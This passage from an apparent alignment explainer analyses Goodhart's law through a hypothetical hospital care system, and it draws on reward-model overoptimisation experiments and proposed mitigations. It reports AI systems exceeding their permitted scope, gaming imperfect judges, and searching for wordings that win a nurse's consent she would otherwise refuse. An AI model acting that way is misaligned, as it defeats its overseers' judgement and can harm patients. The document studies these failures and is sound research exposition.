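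Judging by the report's wording, a missing concept is the less likely explanation. A model that does not *reliably* stay within its scope presumably does so some of the time, and much weaker models could explain what it means to exceed one's authority. The case looks more like the care system with $w = 0.5$, which respects the patient's interests until that means giving up too much. But the tests may have included permissions that reasonable people would have read differently, as in the disputed cases under the Model Spec.

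The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. If the model misunderstood its scope, OpenAI could write clearer permissions or add examples of where they end. If it understood its scope and exceeded it anyway, a clearer document would only help it describe the violation more accurately, and OpenAI would have to change what training rewards when a task can't be finished within the rules.

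## How close the match has to be

Suppose training succeeds, and the care system pursues a goal defined by its own concept of pain, which agrees with a nurse's in almost every case. The fifth step of the argument is that this match is close enough, even when the system searches a vast range of plans for the one that scores highest.

When an AI searches for the plan its concept rates highest, it passes over plans the concept underrates, usually with little loss, but becomes more likely to choose plans the concept overrates. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code and so gave them a reason to write long programs. Similarly, a search for the best case under the AI's concept tends to find cases where that concept differs from ours.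 Yudkowsky adds that this happens even if the AI's ratings are right on average.

### One mistake in a thousand

Suppose the care system's concept of "free of pain" wrongly accepts one plan in every 1,000, and gives those plans its highest scores. They might be plans that paralyse the patient, since no real treatment leaves anyone so perfectly calm. A system that picked a plan at random would make this mistake 0.1% of the time. If it instead draws up 10,000 plans independently and carries out the best, the chance that at least one of them is a mistake is

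$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99995.$$

Mistakes score highest, so this is also the chance that the system carries one out. Greater accuracy helps only until the search grows to match it:

| Plans searched | If 1 in 1,000 is a mistake | If 1 in a million is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1% |
| 10 million | almost 100% | 99.995% |

The calculation assumes that mistakes outrank good plans. If they only tied with thousands of good plans, the system would rarely pick a mistake. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even milder case, in which the AI's score is always too high by the same amount. The ranking is still right, so the search does no harm.

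### How much of the score is real

Concepts may also be slightly wrong about everything. Let $V$ be a plan's true value and $X$ the error in the AI's rating, so that the AI's score is $U = V + X$. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If the AI picks the highest-scoring of a million plans, that plan typically scores about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, or 6.9. Value and error contribute equally on average, so the plan's true value is about 3.4. Without the errors, the AI would typically have found a plan worth about 4.9. The errors therefore remove about 30% of the possible gain, but a longer search still produces a better plan.

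The result is very different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1. Among a million plans, the largest error will be about 1,000, and it will usually exceed the next largest by hundreds. Almost all true values still lie between −5 and 5, so they have practically no effect on which plan wins, and the winner is on average worth no more than a plan chosen at random.

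Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They treat optimisation as keeping only the plans that score at least $t$, and let $t$ rise without limit. If the error satisfies a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

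If large errors instead become rare faster than any exponential curve, and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as selection intensifies. On a normal curve, each further point is harder to reach than the last, so a high total most likely combines some value with some error. Each further point becomes easier when the error has a heavy tail, and a high total then most likely comes from one enormous error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the post that led to the paper, notes that mild selection helps even in the heavy-tailed case, where the expected value rises at first and then falls back as the search intensifies.

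El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that in their model the tail of the error distribution determines which one applies.

All this makes the errors sound like random noise. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that real errors are nothing like noise, because a proxy works in ordinary situations and breaks down in others. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they would not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. If errors depend on the true value, light tails no longer guarantee a good outcome. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which $V$ follows the standard normal curve and the AI rates exceptional plans exactly, but its ratings of ordinary plans, those worth between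 −1 and 1, have a normal error with a variance of 4. At a high enough threshold, nearly every plan that passes is an ordinary one with a large error. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the true value as 0. It works out at 1, because the better ordinary plans need less error to pass, but in either case more searching stops helping.)

When the error depends on the true value, a lighter tail can even be worse than a heavier one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which errors tend to be largest where the true value is smallest. Optimisation then drives the true value towards zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. So to tell whether the care system's concept is safe to optimise, we would need to know which plans it gets wrong, not just its error rate and the size of its worst errors.

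### Training against an imperfect judge

Researchers can observe such errors directly in experiments with language models. They train a model to score highly with a judge, usually another model trained to recognise good answers, and then check the results with a better judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the better judge's score first rose, roughly with the square root of the model's divergence from its starting point, and then fell.

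Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern in medicine. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using a cheap language model to mark its answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. The drop was only a few points in medicine but about 22 points on science questions. The stronger judge can make mistakes too, but as Yang and colleagues point out, a fixed bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises.

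In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal reasoning and tested it on 320 questions it had not seen in training. After training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and improved on only 4. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and much more legal jargon. It had learned to satisfy a concept closer to "sounds like a lawyer" than to "is correct".

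The same thing can happen without any training. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a prompt change raised the measured quality of a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had only picked up the expected wording, and it identified defects no more precisely than before.

Researchers can also make an ordinary image classifier confidently misidentify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Kwa and colleagues searched in a similar way for strings of text that a judge of chatbot answers would rate highly. The best string scored only about two points above typical answers, and a chatbot would almost never have produced it. This suggests that the judge's errors are light-tailed, although the search covered very few of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline Gao, Schulman and Hilton found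 came from errors that depend on the true value.

These judges were much weaker than the best current models, and a more capable care system would presumably have a better concept of pain. But it would also search more plans and could find stranger ones. The fifth step requires its concept of pain to improve at least as fast as its search, and none of these experiments measured whether it does.

### Cases that nobody has decided

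We can call an AI's classification an error only if our own concept settles the case. Sometimes it doesn't, as Yudkowsky shows with carbon-14. A diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons discovers that some carbon atoms have two more neutrons than most. These atoms form the same chemical bonds but are heavier and slowly decay into nitrogen. Nobody who said "carbon" before the discovery of neutrons had decided whether the word included these atoms. Rebinding the goal to the new physics therefore requires a choice that the old concept left open.

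The choice matters little for diamonds, but it matters more for Yudkowsky's other example, whether a chimpanzee is a person. For most of history, people applied the word "person" to whole human beings and had little need to say which parts of a mind mattered. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, but with smaller frontal cortexes, and they lack recursive language. People who disagree about whether a chimpanzee is a person may agree on the facts about its brain, because the question is mostly how much we should care about chimpanzees. An AI that redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would settle that question, perhaps without anybody noticing that it had made a moral judgement.

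The hard case on the ward is a patient who is free of pain because the system has permanently sedated her. Suppose the painkiller ends her pain with probability 0.9, as before, and deep sedation does so with probability 0.99. A care system with a flawless concept of pain would then sedate her permanently, and it would correctly classify her as free of pain.

Doctors sometimes keep dying patients deeply sedated when nothing else relieves their suffering, and most people regard that as a kindness. Doing the same to a patient with a broken leg would be a catastrophe. The difference is the waking life that the second patient would lose, and a better concept of pain can't explain it. The hospital could add "and awake" to the goal, but other hard cases would remain. Some patients on morphine say that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it. Whether they are free of pain depends on what we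 wanted to spare them. Concepts such as fairness, which is far below temperature on the graded list, leave many more cases like this undecided.

### Noticing that a concept has split

Armstrong's work on model splintering is meant to deal with such cases. In *Model splintering formalism*, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. It splinters when a finer model replaces it and one case in the old model corresponds to several in the new. In the care system's training, "no pain" might almost always occur with "awake by the next day", so the old model would not need to separate them. Permanent sedation separates them, because the patient has no pain but never wakes.

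Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept to such a situation. Here, the candidate extensions might be "no pain" and "no pain and awake", which fit the earlier cases equally well. The painkiller scores 0.9 under both, while sedation scores 0.99 under the first and 0 under the second. A system that chose the plan with the best worst-case score would give the painkiller without being told which goal was right.

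This works only if the system includes the right candidates. If "and awake" is missing, the system will detect no conflict. With too many candidates, caution may rule out everything useful. For example, "no pain and no new drugs" also fits every earlier case, and a system that gave it weight would never try a better painkiller. To discard that candidate but keep "and awake", the system needs some information about what people value.

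Armstrong points out that safety measures can splinter too. One proposal limits an agent's power by measuring how well it could achieve various other goals. This works in typical situations, but an agent might keep its measured power low by building a second machine that holds the power instead.

### Making the concept harder to fool

Better classifiers should leave fewer mistakes for a search to find. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30–50% of the marking criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones every time. On science questions, this cut the decline in the stronger judge's score from 21.5 points to as little as 16.4. That is a useful improvement for a very simple change, but the score still fell a lot.

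Results from image classifiers are more encouraging. Researchers can train a classifier on pictures that they have altered to fool it. If they then change a photograph of a cat until this classifier labels it a dog, the result often looks like a dog to people as well. A diamond maximiser with a concept this robust might at least aim for something we would recognise as diamond. But this training protects mainly against the kinds of alteration it included, and a result can look right to people and still be wrong, as when a paralysed patient looks comfortable. A robust concept of "appears comfortable" would make the care system better at making patients look comfortable, whether or not they were.

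### Staying near familiar cases

Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, because its judge is more reliable near that behaviour. They usually measure the distance by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail badly when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can then get an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence.

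To see why, suppose the original model reaches some outcome once in a million attempts, and the judge mistakenly gives it a score of 1,000. If training raises its frequency to one in 100, the average score rises by about 10. The divergence is only

$$0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 0.08.$$

For the same divergence, a model could raise a normally distributed true value by only 0.4 standard deviations, so the penalty hardly discourages the mistake.

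Chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance, works better here. In a later note, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* recommends a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that uses this measure to limit the gap between proxy and true reward if the two are sufficiently correlated to begin with. The divergence sums $(p-q)^2/q$ over outcomes with new probability $p$ and old probability $q$. This is about $0.01^2/0.000001 = 100$ for the mistaken outcome, but only about 0.17 for the honest improvement. A strict enough limit on the divergence would therefore rule out the exploit and allow the improvement.

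However, a small distance does not always keep the judge reliable. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on a set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, when the logged divergence was still below 0.01. The sample is small and the divergence approximate, but the judge's errors evidently began while the distance was small. Staying near familiar cases also gives up much of what people want from a very capable system, such as a treatment that no doctor has thought of.

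### Stopping early

Another option is to let the system optimise, but less hard. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a model should move from its starting point if its judge has learned from $M$ comparisons between answers. With a limit $K$ on the divergence, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

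Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the judge isn't accurate enough to support further gains, and optimizing harder risks exploiting its errors. More feedback raises the ceiling on gains slowly. By this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%. The formula closely fitted the best results in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although a large model made the comparisons instead of people.

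Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about far more capable agents. They compare agents of different abilities, each with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. An untrained robot falls over and does little harm whatever its goal, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something we would hate. The paper gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

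It's unclear how close present systems are to meeting those conditions. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains much information about what people want. We can't tell from the theorem whether that writing contains enough information about pain, or whether a system would use it.

The right amount of optimisation is also hard to find. Yang and colleagues could see that their medical model was at its best around step 240 only because they had a stronger judge. If the care system's concept of pain is better than any other judge the hospital has, nobody will be able to tell when the system is at its best.

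### Asking people

When a case is doubtful, an AI can ask. A care system about to sedate a patient permanently could ask her or a nurse first, and a single answer would settle it. People can also decide cases like the chimpanzee's openly, whereas an AI might decide them by accident.

Answers help less if the system keeps optimising against what it learned from them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly updated a judge with new ratings from a stronger "expert" model. Each update realigned the judge with the expert, but when the judge learned only from numerical ratings, the model in training over-optimised against it again within 200 steps. A judge that also learned from the expert's written feedback resisted over-optimisation better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining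 judges on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

Asking people also leads to a regress, because the system has to identify the people it should ask. "Person" is itself a concept in the system's model and may split in the same ways as other concepts. Even a system that could still find its programmers after every change in its model of physics would face harder cases, such as whether to consult an accurate simulation of a nurse, or a patient whose wishes it had changed with drugs. It couldn't settle these cases by asking people, because it would already need to know whom to ask.

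Approval can also go wrong under optimisation. Suppose a nurse would refuse a plan if she understood it, but one in 1,000 ways of describing it would win her consent. A system that describes its plans plainly will seldom use one of those descriptions, but searching 10,000 descriptions for the one most likely to get a "yes" will almost certainly turn one up.

The hospital could stop the regress by fixing in advance whom the system asks and how it words the question, and by training it not to influence either. The system's concept of a nurse would then only have to work for ordinary nurses on an ordinary ward, where a rough match is enough. This protection depends on the fourth step, since the system must prioritize the nurse's honest answer over her consent. It also depends on the nurse being able to follow the plan. If the plan is too complicated, she can judge only how it looks, and her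 answer may be no better than the monitor's.
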